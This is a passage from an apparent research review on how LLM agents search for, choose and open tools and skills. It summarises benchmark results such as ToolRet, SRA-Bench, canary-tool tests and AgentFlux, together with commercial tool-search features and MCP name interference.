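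The wording of requests also affects retrieval. Liu and colleagues trained BGE-M3 on part of the set of 1,100 requests, then tested it with the same library on requests from other sources. Coverage was 91.8 percent on requests in the familiar style, but only 0.7 percent on requests from the APIGen dataset and zero on those from the ToolACE dataset. The training had made the model worse at requests written in other ways. Unusual vocabulary cannot be the reason for the drop, since plain BM25 covered 75.0 percent of the APIGen requests.

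Training on a mixture of sources largely prevented this, with coverage of 85.2 percent across all 19. Further training on 20 examples from APIGen raised coverage of that source from 0.7 to 93.2 percent, but training on five had no effect. A high score may therefore mainly reflect how closely the test requests resemble the training requests. If a company tunes a retriever on its own past requests, the retriever could fail when a new group of users writes differently.

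Even two scores for the same model on ToolRet may not be comparable. Bge-base had full recall at 10 of 21.3 percent in the original study and 50.7 percent in Zhang's. The original study searched the whole library for each request, while Zhang searched only the tools from the dataset the request came from. The original study also weighted the three categories of tool equally, while Zhang weighted each request equally. Partee and colleagues measured BM25's recall at 10 on web services at 40.4 percent, compared with 24.6 percent in the original study. They therefore compare systems by their improvement over BM25 in the same set-up, which is safer than comparing scores directly.

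Labels cause further errors. ToolRet merges tools from many datasets but accepts only the answer from the dataset that supplied the request, so its gold labels can leave out other suitable tools. Shi, Wang and colleagues defend this rule, saying that similar tools often differ in their arguments or scope. Sorathiya and colleagues found that one source, with 500 requests, had labels that pointed to tools missing from their copy of the library. Removing that source raised every method's score by about two points.

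### Searching the library or showing all of it

An agent can skip the search if the model can read the whole library. Sorathiya and colleagues compared this approach with searching first, using Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, on libraries of 10 to 7,278 tools. The model picked a tool from the full library in one condition and ranked 15 candidates retrieved by BM25 in the other.

With 10 tools, the model's first choice was correct for 85 percent of requests when it saw every tool and 81 percent when it searched first. With 7,278 tools, its accuracy was 12 percent when it saw every tool and 39 percent when it searched first. Sorathiya and colleagues report that searching first becomes more accurate at around 500 tools.

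The 12 percent is not a fair measure of how well a model can choose from a long list. With 5,000 or more tools, the list did not fit in the prompt, so the system cut it off alphabetically. At full size, this removed 4,023 of the 7,278 tools, so the model could not have chosen them.

The crossover point is also uncertain. The comparison used only 100 requests, and in the paper's appendix the search method is 7 to 17 points ahead at sizes between 50 and 1,000 tools, which doesn't fit easily with a crossover at 500. A model with a larger context or better attention to long lists would probably raise the crossover point. On a separate library of 332 tools, reading everything scored slightly higher than searching, at 76.2 percent against 74.1.

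With the full library, the initial BM25 search placed a correct tool among the 15 candidates for about 56 percent of requests. The model then ranked a correct tool first in about 70 percent of those cases, which gives the overall 39 percent. On the full set of 7,961 requests, 68 percent of the errors came from that first search.

A better ranking model therefore helps little in a large library. When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Nova Micro as the reranker, accuracy on the full library rose only from 38.9 to 41.9 percent. On the library of 332 tools, where the first search rarely missed completely, accuracy rose from 78.2 to 94.6 percent.

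In the first step of *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, before any search, a language model rewrites each tool's entry to add a summary, keywords, and examples of when to use it. This made almost no difference to the ordinary ToolRet entries, most of which already had good descriptions. When Sorathiya and colleagues removed everything but the tools' names, enrichment raised accuracy from 8.5 to 34.1 percent. That was far below the 72.0 percent for the original descriptions without enrichment, so a language model can only partly make up for missing documentation.

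### Tool search in commercial products

Research systems such as MCP-Zero and RAG-MCP (Gan and Sun, 2025) tested letting agents search for MCP tools before the large AI companies offered tool search. Anthropic and OpenAI now build it into their developer platforms, in different forms.

Anthropic offers two kinds of search. In one, Claude writes a regular expression, a pattern such as ".*weather.*" that matches any text containing "weather". In the other, it writes an ordinary query for BM25. Both search the names and descriptions of tools and of their arguments. Neither uses embeddings, though developers can supply their own search that does. A search with no matches returns an empty list instead of an error, so Claude has to recognise that it should try different words.

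OpenAI's version relies more on the model's reading. According to its documentation, developers should sort tools into groups of fewer than ten, each with a short description. The model first sees only the group names and descriptions, then loads a group's tools when it needs them. This avoids ranking thousands of tools, but a vague group description can keep the model from finding any tool in the group.

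Neither company's documentation gives accuracy figures, but both have published some elsewhere. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) reports that tool search raised accuracy on internal tests with large tool libraries from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not describe the tasks or say how many tools the libraries contained.

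OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, reports a test on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers available. Tool search cut token use by 47 percent and left accuracy unchanged. The gain in accuracy was 25 points for the oldest of the three models, 8.6 for the next and zero for the newest. Newer models may handle long lists of tools better, but the tests differed, and three results from two companies are weak evidence for a trend.

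For the newest models, the main benefit of tool search may be lower token use, though this depends on the task. Compared with a fixed list of 100 tools, Partee and colleagues' search reduced input tokens by 17 percent in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and by 40 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code. But search used more tokens than a fixed list in sessions with three or more searches and in short lookups in libraries of 8 to 37 tools, because every search adds a turn to the conversation.

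### When a well-ranked tool does not work

All of these measures compare a list of tools with labels, but they do not test whether the agent can use those tools. *GRETEL* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a language model try the top five candidates for ToolBench requests. Only 15 percent of the trials succeeded. In 42 percent, the model could not construct a valid call, often because the request lacked a required value. Another 25 percent returned nothing useful, and 18 percent failed because of server or login errors.

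The 85 percent failure rate partly reflects how the test worked. Most requests need only a few tools, so a list of five usually includes some wrong ones, which should fail. The model, rather than the tool, may also have caused some of the invalid calls.

Trial calls can still reveal problems that a description does not. For example, a tool called FlightsPro initially ranked first for a request for a one-way flight from San Francisco to New York, but it required an airline code, which the user had not given. GRETEL moved it below Kayak's flight search, which worked with the information in the request. Wu and colleagues report that reordering tools this way raised the share of requests passing their functional test within the top ten from 69.0 to 82.6 percent. The exact gains are uncertain because the table with these figures also gives a higher recall for the top five than for the top ten,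 which is impossible for a single ranked list.

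## Deciding whether to open what was found

After a search, the agent usually has only names and short descriptions until it opens a document. If it opens none and works from memory, even a perfect search does little to improve the result.

### Choosing from a short description

According to *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two open-source coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, all handle skills this way. This design is called progressive disclosure. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) compares it with loading every skill in full at the start. Progressive disclosure used fewer tokens at every library size, and agents identified the right skills at least as well in all but one set-up, though the extra model call often made them slower.

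The agent must decide whether to open a skill from a description of a line or two, and even that may be missing. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that 26.4 percent of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description to guide the choice. *@skills* (2026) adds that users who have never heard of a skill cannot notice that the agent ignored it. Many skill authors therefore fill their descriptions with conditions for using the skill. The main skill from the payments company Stripe has about 150 words of these conditions.

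### The same candidates, shown in different ways

Su and colleagues built SRA-Bench, a benchmark that separates the decision to open a skill from the search. Its 5,400 tasks come from six existing test sets, which cover theorems, formal logic, questions that require tools, medical calculation, competition mathematics and programming. For each theorem, logical pattern, medical calculator and so on, a language model drafted a skill and people revised it. The resulting 636 gold skills are part of a library of 26,262 skills, the rest of which come from the web.

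The researchers searched this library with BM25 and compared three ways of showing the results to a model. They also ran the model with no skill and with the gold skill supplied. These are the average scores of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from 2024:

| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 47.8% |
| The full text of the first search result | 52.7% |
| Names and descriptions of 50 candidates, free to open any or none | 48.5% |
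| The same 50 candidates, required to pick one | 59.2% |
| The gold skill | 64.4% |

The gold skill raised the model's score by 16.6 points over its score without skills. The gain was 11.4 points when the model had to pick from the 50 candidates, and 0.7 points when it could decide whether to open one. Both conditions used the same list, so the search cannot explain the difference. When given the choice, the model opened a skill in only 11.1 percent of tasks.

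The problem is clearest in medical calculation. When Su and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to rank the 50 candidates, it put the right calculator first for 89.5 percent of these tasks. When required to pick one, it scored 79.4 percent, almost as high as the 79.7 percent it reached with the gold skill. When free to decide whether to open a skill, it did so in 0.9 percent of the tasks and scored 59.5 percent. Such an agent would have the Cockcroft-Gault calculator on its list and could identify it if asked, but would still work out the patient's creatinine clearance from memory.

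All six open-weight models scored lower when they were free to decide, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Required to pick one | Free to decide | Tasks in which the free agent opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.2% | 48.5% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3% | 43.2% | 21.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 56.6% | 46.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.4% | 55.3% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.8% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
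| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 36.3% | 72.1% |

The two models that opened skills most often lost the least, which suggests that failing to open skills causes much of the loss. However, six models are too few to be sure, and the conditions also differ in timing, because a model that must pick a skill does so before it starts the task, while a free agent decides as it works. Qwen3-235B even did slightly better on theorems and logic when it could decide for itself.

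### Adding irrelevant skills

Su and colleagues also tested lists that always included the gold skill, along with zero, two, four or eight distractors from the top results of a keyword search and an embedding search. Accuracy fell as they added distractors, most steeply when the model received the full text of every candidate. In a related test, they gave models the full text of the top one, two, four or eight search results. Scores often rose at first, because a longer list is more likely to include the gold skill, and then usually declined. Showing only names and descriptions gave steadier results in both tests.

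This steadiness is a point in favour of progressive disclosure, but it may occur because the agent rarely opens anything on the list, so a bad list has little effect.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, tested agents with far more irrelevant skills installed. They used 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies suitable skills for each task, and kept those skills installed throughout. With no irrelevant skills added, agents running on three open-weight models opened 73.6 percent of the suitable skills. With 1,000 added, they opened 27.4 percent, and the share of runs in which they opened no skills rose from 9.3 to 51.6 percent. They seldom opened a wrong skill instead.

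The tasks were the same in every condition, so the decline cannot mean that the agents needed the skills less. The models could also still recognise most of the right skills. When they had to choose skills from the full list without doing the task, they selected 73.9 percent of the gold ones.

The researchers tested two other explanations on ten of the tasks, again with 1,000 irrelevant skills. Agents opened 18.6 percent of the gold skills in the ordinary set-up, and 63.9 percent when placeholders of about the same length replaced the names, descriptions and locations of the irrelevant skills. Replacing only the descriptions had nearly the same effect. The list stayed about as long in both cases, so its length is not the main problem. But both replacements also leave the gold descriptions as the only readable ones, which makes them easy to spot.

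The second explanation is that choosing skills competes with doing the task. An instruction to consider skills before starting raised the share of gold skills opened to 44.6 percent, still well below the masked condition. The agents' initial plans named 39.9 percent of the gold skills, compared with 70.6 percent when choosing skills was the models' only task. Agents did not always follow even a good plan. In one run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control simulation, opened only the first and failed the task.

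If a skill's description can make an agent less likely to load other skills, the long lists of conditions that authors write may help their own skills but hurt the rest of the library. Liu, Chen and Zhang recommend selecting a few skills in a separate step and showing the agent only those. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, this raised the share of tasks that GLM-5 solved in at least one of three runs from 42.7 to 58.5 percent. The extra step took a median of 19 seconds, and a fixed shortlist can omit a skill that the agent needs later.

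Success rates alone may not show that an agent is failing to open relevant skills. On a subset of 37 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3 percent of the gold skills, but only 30.9 percent when researchers added 1,000 irrelevant skills. Its success rate fell only from 64.9 to 62.2 percent, a difference of one task.

### Whether agents open skills at the right times

Su and colleagues conclude that agents open skills at similar rates whether or not a gold skill is on the list, and whether or not the task requires one. They tested the six open-weight models and two stronger ones, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4. The table shows how often each model opened any skill. The last two columns cover only tasks with a gold skill listed, split by whether the same model had solved the task without skills.

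| Model | Gold skill listed | Gold skill not listed | Solved without skills | Not solved without skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8% | 16.9% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 64.1% | 84.5% | 69.4% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 30.4% | 17.3% | 28.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 14.3% | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.4% | 14.5% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57.8% | 35.3% | 59.5% | 56.0% |
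| GLM-5.1 | 43.5% | 8.2% | 45.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 3.6% | 34.4% | 40.2% |

The first half of the conclusion fits most of the open-weight models. Llama-3.3-70B even opened skills a little more often when the gold skill was missing. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 are exceptions. GPT-5.4 was ten times as likely to open a skill when a gold one was listed, and GLM-5.1 was five times as likely. Su and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions in their detailed results.

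Part of the gap for GPT-5.4 may come from the kind of task. It opened a skill in 74.7 percent of medical calculations but only 0.4 percent of logic problems, and BM25 found the gold skill much more often for the medical tasks. GPT-5.4 could therefore appear to respond to the gold skill when it is actually responding to the subject.

Across all eight models, agents opened a skill in 36.9 percent of the tasks they had solved alone and in the same share of those they had not. GPT-5.4 showed the largest difference in the sensible direction, opening skills more often for tasks it had not solved alone, but the difference was under six percentage points.

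Pooling different kinds of task can mislead here, too. Llama-3.1-8B opened a skill in only 2.9 percent of tasks from ToolQA, the set of questions that require tools, compared with at least 86 percent in each of the other five sets. It also solved few ToolQA tasks without help, so they make up a large part of the group it could not solve alone and lower the rate at which it opened skills in that group. Within a single kind of task, a model might be better at opening skills when it needs them than these averages suggest.

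### Whether skipping a skill is an error

GPT-5.4 had a gold skill on its list in 4,520 of the 5,400 tasks. It opened a gold skill in about 1,566 of those 4,520 (35 percent), only other skills in about 89, and nothing in about 2,865. When it did open something, it nearly always opened a gold skill, and most of its apparent failures were tasks where it opened nothing.

But GPT-5.4 had solved about 1,830 of those 2,865 tasks without any skill, so skipping the skill may have been efficient for them. In the other 1,035 or so, 23 percent of the 4,520 tasks, it had failed without a skill and still did not open one.

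Some of the 1,830 tasks could have benefited from a skill, because a model that solves a task once may fail on the next attempt. A skill also would not have fixed all of the 1,035 failures. For Llama-3.3-70B, supplying the gold skill reduced the number of failed tasks by about a third. Su and colleagues did not include GPT-5.4 in that comparison, so its reduction is unknown.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) separates need (whether the model can do the task adequately alone), utility (how much a tool call improves the result) and cost. The improvement can never exceed the need, since a model that already answers correctly has nothing to gain. A model that needs help may also gain nothing if the tool is bad or the model uses it badly. By this standard, an agent makes a mistake when it skips a skill whose expected benefit is worth the cost.

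Opening a relevant skill can make an agent perform worse. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in three agent programs. Supplying the benchmark's skills and telling agents to use them raised the average pass rate in all nine combinations of model and program, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 of the tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. The skills for one exam-scheduling task favoured integer programming, a demanding method of exact optimisation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in Codex, passed all three attempts without the skills and ran out of time on all three with them. GPT-5.5, also in Codex, passed all three with the skills, on one attempt by switching to a simpler method when its solver stopped.

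On average, these skills were worth opening, but skipping one is not always a mistake. An agent may also need to open a skill because a company wants its own procedure followed, even when the agent could reach an acceptable result another way. Lee and colleagues note that in such cases the developer can supply the procedure directly or require the agent to load it.

### Recognising a need and acting on it

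An agent that wrongly skips a tool may not have recognised that it needed one, or may have recognised the need but not acted on it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes in four small models with three to eight billion parameters. They gave the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

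The researchers determined separately for each model which questions required a tool. They had the model answer every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if at least one answer was wrong. This test is stricter than the single attempt in SRA-Bench. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model called it.

The models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions. In arithmetic, Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 percent of problems and failed to call it when needed on 3.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B failed to call it when needed on 39.0 percent.

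Still, in seven of the eight combinations of model and test, the model called the tool more often when it needed to. Qwen3-8B called the calculator for 76 percent of the arithmetic problems where it needed one and 45 percent of the others. Because each test contains one broad kind of task, these results support the suspicion that the SRA-Bench averages hide some sensitivity to need, although deciding whether to call a calculator is simpler than choosing a skill.

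To look inside the models, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state, the list of numbers inside the network at a given layer and word, and predicts something from it:

output = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples. An output above 0.5 means the probe predicts that the model needs the tool. A second probe of the same form predicted whether the model would call the tool.

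Both predictions worked fairly well on new questions, though need was harder to predict for factual questions than for arithmetic. If the models based their calls directly on need, the weights of the two probes should point in similar directions. But the directions were almost unrelated in the final layers at the end of the question, just before the model starts its reply. In a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, their cosine similarity there was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions.

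Cheng, Fan and colleagues then traced each question for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B from the actual need, through the first probe's verdict, to the model's action. By far the most common error was a correct verdict followed by the wrong action. They describe this as a gap between knowing and doing.

That description assumes that the probe's verdict is the model's own judgement. The researchers trained the probe on the correct labels, so its success shows that the hidden states contain information about whether a tool is needed, but not that the model uses this information as a belief. Because a good probe makes few errors, the method also assigns most of the remaining errors to the step after it. The models seemed to recognise much less when asked directly. When asked to answer yes or no to whether it needed a tool, Llama-3.1-8B answered no for every factual question.

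The researchers used the probe to control tool calls, forcing a call when it predicted a need and blocking the call otherwise. On new arithmetic problems, this reduced mismatches between needing a tool and calling one from 41.6 to 9.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8 to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains on factual questions were smaller. These figures measure whether the models called tools appropriately, not how many more questions they answered correctly.

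*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found that models' hidden states contain a clear signal of whether a tool is needed, but that the models' decisions did not follow it. Its method uses a probe to choose whether the model's reply opens with a sentence saying that it needs a tool or one saying that it can answer directly.

### Pages that agents find but never open

Agents that search for documents also have to decide what to open. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, built a system called Sieve that shows an agent a card for each web page. The card lists the page's title and section headings and includes a short extract chosen to match the query. The agent then opens a single section. The researchers compared Sieve with an ordinary agent that opens whole pages, and sorted the wrong answers into three groups:

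- **Retrieval failure:** no gold page appeared in any search.
- **Selection failure:** a gold page appeared, but the agent never opened any part of one.
- **Synthesis failure:** the agent opened a gold page and still answered incorrectly.

In one selection failure, the search returned three of the four gold pages, but the agent opened only sections of a page listing the world's largest mosques. It answered "Faisal Mosque", but the correct answer was Taj-ul-Masajid, a mosque in India.

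The main cause of failure depended on the questions. On a version of BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions over about 100,000 web pages, retrieval failed on 42.7 to 46.5 percent of questions. Sieve answered 34.5 percent exactly correctly, leaving about 23 percent for selection and synthesis failures together. So even when a gold page appeared in the results, the agent answered incorrectly about 40 percent of the time.

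On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a gold page appeared for about 95 percent of questions. Synthesis failures occurred on 48.2 to 60.1 percent of all questions in these sets. On HotpotQA, this leaves at most about 8 percent for retrieval and selection failures combined.

Selection failures are therefore much rarer on HotpotQA than unopened skills on SRA-Bench. One likely reason is that a search agent's job is to find and read pages, while an agent with a skill library can often attempt the task without opening a skill.

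The definitions also keep the number of selection failures low. They count it as a synthesis failure when an agent needs two articles but opens only one, or opens the wrong section of the right page. Exact scoring adds more synthesis failures when an agent gives the right answer in different words.

Sieve had fewer selection failures than the ordinary agent on all three sets. In a separate test, Wang, Chen and colleagues removed the extracts of up to 25 words from the cards but left the search and the section headings unchanged. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points on HotpotQA, 4.3 on MuSiQue and 6.8 on BrowseComp-Plus.

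## Choosing between similar tools

An agent that has decided to use a tool may have several plausible ones on its list. In the kidney example, the search could return these tools alongside the Cockcroft-Gault calculator:

- "creatinine_clearance", which looks up the patient's last recorded value and calculates nothing
- a calculator that needs a 24-hour urine collection, which the patient has not done
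- the hospital's own calculator, which works only after a login
- a calculator that uses the 2009 version of CKD-EPI, which a 2021 version replaced
- a calculator for children

To reject similar but unsuitable tools, an agent has to check what each tool does rather than what its name suggests. It also has to check whether it has the necessary inputs, whether another step must come first, whether the data or method is current, and whether the tool's scope fits the task.

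### Canary tools

*Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) tests these checks separately by planting altered copies of real tools, called canaries, among the originals. It uses six canaries for each of 12 tools, which cover weather, mathematics, files, search and databases. Each canary has a particular flaw, so a call to it indicates which check the agent missed.

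Eight models attempted 120 tasks three times each. Each task included canaries of the types chosen for it among the real tools. The table shows how often a model called at least one canary of a given type when that type was present. The hosted models are six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Type of canary | How it differs from the real tool | Hosted models, average | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
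|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic decoy | Similar name, but the description says that it returns cached data | 2.1% | 14.4% | 11.7% |
| Parameter trap | Requires a key that the agent does not have | 0.8% | 24.5% | 29.2% |
| Prerequisite blindness | Needs a login that the description does not mention | 9.4% | 20.9% | 18.1% |
| Temporal decoy | Carries an outdated date or version | 0.9% | 25.5% | 16.7% |
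| Granularity trap | Handles one fixed case, such as the weather in one city | 2.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Capability mirage | Claims inflated powers, such as "research-grade" accuracy | 21.6% | 19.7% | 28.4% |

Beyond the five checks, the capability mirage tests whether an agent prefers a tool that merely sounds more powerful. In one run, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, had to convert 5 miles to kilometres and called "advanced_convert_units" instead of "convert_units". It chose the more powerful-sounding tool in 57.9 percent of the tasks that included a capability mirage.

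Capability mirages and prerequisite canaries caught the hosted models most often, and their flaws are also the hardest to see. Nothing in a capability mirage's description proves its claim false, and a prerequisite canary doesn't mention the login it requires, though it does hint at private data, so calling either can be a reasonable guess. The other four types show their flaw in the name, description or arguments, and the hosted models seldom missed it. Even so, calling a granularity trap, one of these four, is not always a clear mistake. When asked for a five-day forecast for Mumbai, Claude Opus 4.8 called "get_forecast_mumbai", which covers the right city but has no argument for the number of days.

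The models differed widely:

| Model | Average share of calls that went to canaries | Runs with at least one such call | Of those runs, share that later called a correct tool | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.0% | 3% | 82% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4% | 9% | 68% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1% | 7% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 11% | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 31% | 55% | 64% |
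| Qwen3-8B | 29.1% | 40% | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 43% | 34% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 45% | 18% | 23% |

A more capable model is not always harder to fool. GPT-5.2 called canaries far more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse than the small Qwen3-8B. The study included only two models from each of the three commercial providers, so it cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of each provider's training.

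Canaries also lowered the success rate of some models. GPT-5.2's completion rate fell by 11 percentage points, while the two Claude models showed no clear change. Across all models, runs that called a canary succeeded 52 percent of the time if they then switched to a correct tool, compared with 16 percent if they did not. Stronger models switch more often and also complete more tasks, so switching probably accounts for only part of that gap.

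Anand and Chattaraj suspected that strong models might only be recognizing telltale phrases, so they reworded the descriptions to be less obvious. The average rate at which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose capability mirages hardly changed, from 7.9 to 7.5 percent of calls. GPT-4.1's rate fell to 49.2 percent, presumably because the boastful wording had made it more likely to choose the mirages.

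### When a stronger model chooses the tool

Canaries show which tools attract an agent, but not how much harm wrong choices do compared with other errors. *AgentFlux* (Kadekodi, Jin et al., 2025) measured this for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model that can run on a personal computer. The study split each tool call into two steps, naming the tool and writing its arguments, and had a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, do one or both. This resembles oracle substitution, except that GPT-5-mini can make mistakes.

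The agent had 12 tools for working with files and attempted 50 multi-step tasks from the MCP-Bench benchmark. The score is the share of expected tool results that the agent produced, as judged by GPT-5.

| Model that chose the tool | Model that wrote the arguments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B | 16.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 28.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.8% |
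| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 88.5% |

Better tool choice added 44.8 points, while better arguments added only 12.8, partly because good arguments are useless in a call to the wrong tool. When GPT-5-mini was already choosing the tools, having it supply the arguments too added 27.7 points, more than twice the gain from better arguments alone.

Kadekodi and colleagues also point to ambiguous descriptions and long tool lists, which small models handle badly. Adding 18 tools from two office applications lowered Qwen's score from 16 to 10.4 percent. The arguments in this test may also have been relatively easy to fill in, since many file operations need little more than a path.

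Confusion between similar tools is probably only part of the problem. In a multi-step task, choosing the next tool also means planning the next step. With instructions that spelled out the tools and arguments, Qwen's score rose only to 22 percent (25.8 percent in the paper's appendix). A model that mainly had trouble telling tools apart should have gained much more. The size of the problem also varies between small models. Qwen-3-8B, which reasons before it answers, scored 52.3 percent on the same tasks without any help.

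### Similar skills

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how similar alternatives affect which skill an agent chooses. For each SkillsBench task, they mixed the gold skill with distractors to make a pool of 5 to 100 skills. The distractors were similar to the gold skill, dissimilar to it, or random.

They used these pools in three experiments, none of which relied on the choices made in another. In the first, an embedding model ranked the skills. In the second, two agents, Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Codex with GPT-5.4, named the skills they would use but did not do the tasks. In the third, the same agents did the tasks with the whole pool available.

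| Distractors | Gold skill ranked first, pool of 5 | Gold skill ranked first, pool of 100 | Share of agents' picks that were gold, pool of 5 | Share of agents' picks that were gold, pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar | 96.6% | 93.2% | 78.9% | 77.8% |
| Random | 97.7% | 84.1% | 78.1% | 69.8% |
| Similar | 70.5% | 53.4% | 53.1% | 43.7% |

Similarity between skills affected accuracy more than the number of skills did. Agents chose less accurately from five similar skills than from 100 dissimilar ones. They often picked the gold skill but added others. With 100 similar skills, GPT-5.4 included the gold skill in 70.5 percent of its selections, but only 31.9 percent of the skills it picked were gold.

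When the agents did the tasks, however, their success rate barely changed as the pools grew from 5 to 100 skills, going from 36.4 to 39.3 percent. Over the same range, the share of opened skills that were gold fell from 29.6 to 3.3 percent, averaged over both agents and all three kinds of pool. Jiang, Huang and colleagues conclude that opening the exact gold skill is neither sufficient nor necessary for success.

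Gemini's results show that opening the right skill is not enough. With 100 similar skills, it opened the gold skill in about 67 percent of runs and completed 36 percent of the tasks, so in at least 31 percent of runs it opened the gold skill and still failed. Only 0.7 percent of the skills it opened were gold, about what we would expect if it opened all 100 skills in two thirds of runs and none in the rest. Its success rate may therefore have stayed stable because it read nearly all the skills, not because it chose well among them.

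Another part of the study helps explain why agents fail even when they have the right skill. The researchers compared 528 sets of matched runs, with and without skills that a language model had written from records of earlier attempts. In 10.0 percent of the runs with a skill, the main problem was that the agent misapplied or ignored its guidance. In other runs, the agent used a faulty algorithm or never ran its work to test it.

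A related skill may help because it can share much of its procedure with the one skill a benchmark accepts. In the same comparisons, the skill mainly gave the agent a procedure to follow, such as an order of steps or a set of checks, in 65.7 percent of cases. It mainly supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5 percent.

The direct evidence that related skills help is weaker. With pools of five, GPT-5.4 completed 44.5 percent of tasks when the distractors were similar and 24.3 percent when they were random, which fits that idea. But it also opened the gold skill in 72.4 percent of runs with similar distractors, compared with 41.6 percent with random ones, and that could account for the difference.

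### Interference between tools

An agent often has similar tools because different developers made them. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) describes how tools that work well separately can, when combined, cause an agent to take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail the task.

The article's main example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share a task. If a developer adds the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the system can do the same job through GitHub's website, the command line or the server. These routes don't share all their information. If one agent switches to a different branch (a separate version of the code) in the browser, the command line stays on the old one. Each route might work well alone, but agents that mix them can lose track of which version they are changing.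 The example is hypothetical, and Microsoft did not measure how often this happens.

Microsoft surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools that shared a name with a tool on another server. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers. When two connected servers use the same tool name, an agent program cannot determine which tool the model is calling. OpenAI's software kit for building agents reports an error, while Claude Code adds an identifier to each name.

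Names that are merely similar can also be confusing. Microsoft lists many similar names for web search tools, including "web_search", "search_web" and "google_search". In a library of 500 tools, *JTPRO* (2026) identifies 109 whose names start the same way as at least one other tool's, for example with "get_user".

Crowding mostly happens when an agent uses one of the few large servers or combines many small ones. Most servers in the survey had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, and the next ten each had more than 100. Tool results can also crowd the context. Half of the tools tested returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than fits in many models' context windows.

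Microsoft recommends that MCP add formal namespaces, which would add each tool's source to its name, and a standard way to group tools so that an agent can choose a category first. Namespaces would prevent identical names, but an agent would still have to choose between two search tools with different prefixes. The article does not test either proposal.

### Shorter lists

If similar tools cause mistakes, one remedy is to show the agent fewer of them. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 370 functions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. The search algorithm BM25 ranked the functions for each of 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to pick one from the top of the list. In one condition, a small program trained for the purpose used the search scores to decide how many functions to show.

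| Functions shown | Right function on the list | Picked when on the list | Picked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average, varying by request | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Claude chose more accurately from shorter lists, but the fixed list of five gave the best overall result because it contained the right function more often. The contrast is sharper for the 23 requests where BM25 ranked the right function second to fifth. Claude picked the right function for 60.9 percent of these requests with the fixed list and about 48 percent with the variable list. The variable list included the right function for only 62.3 percent of the requests, and Claude picked it in 76.8 percent of those cases.

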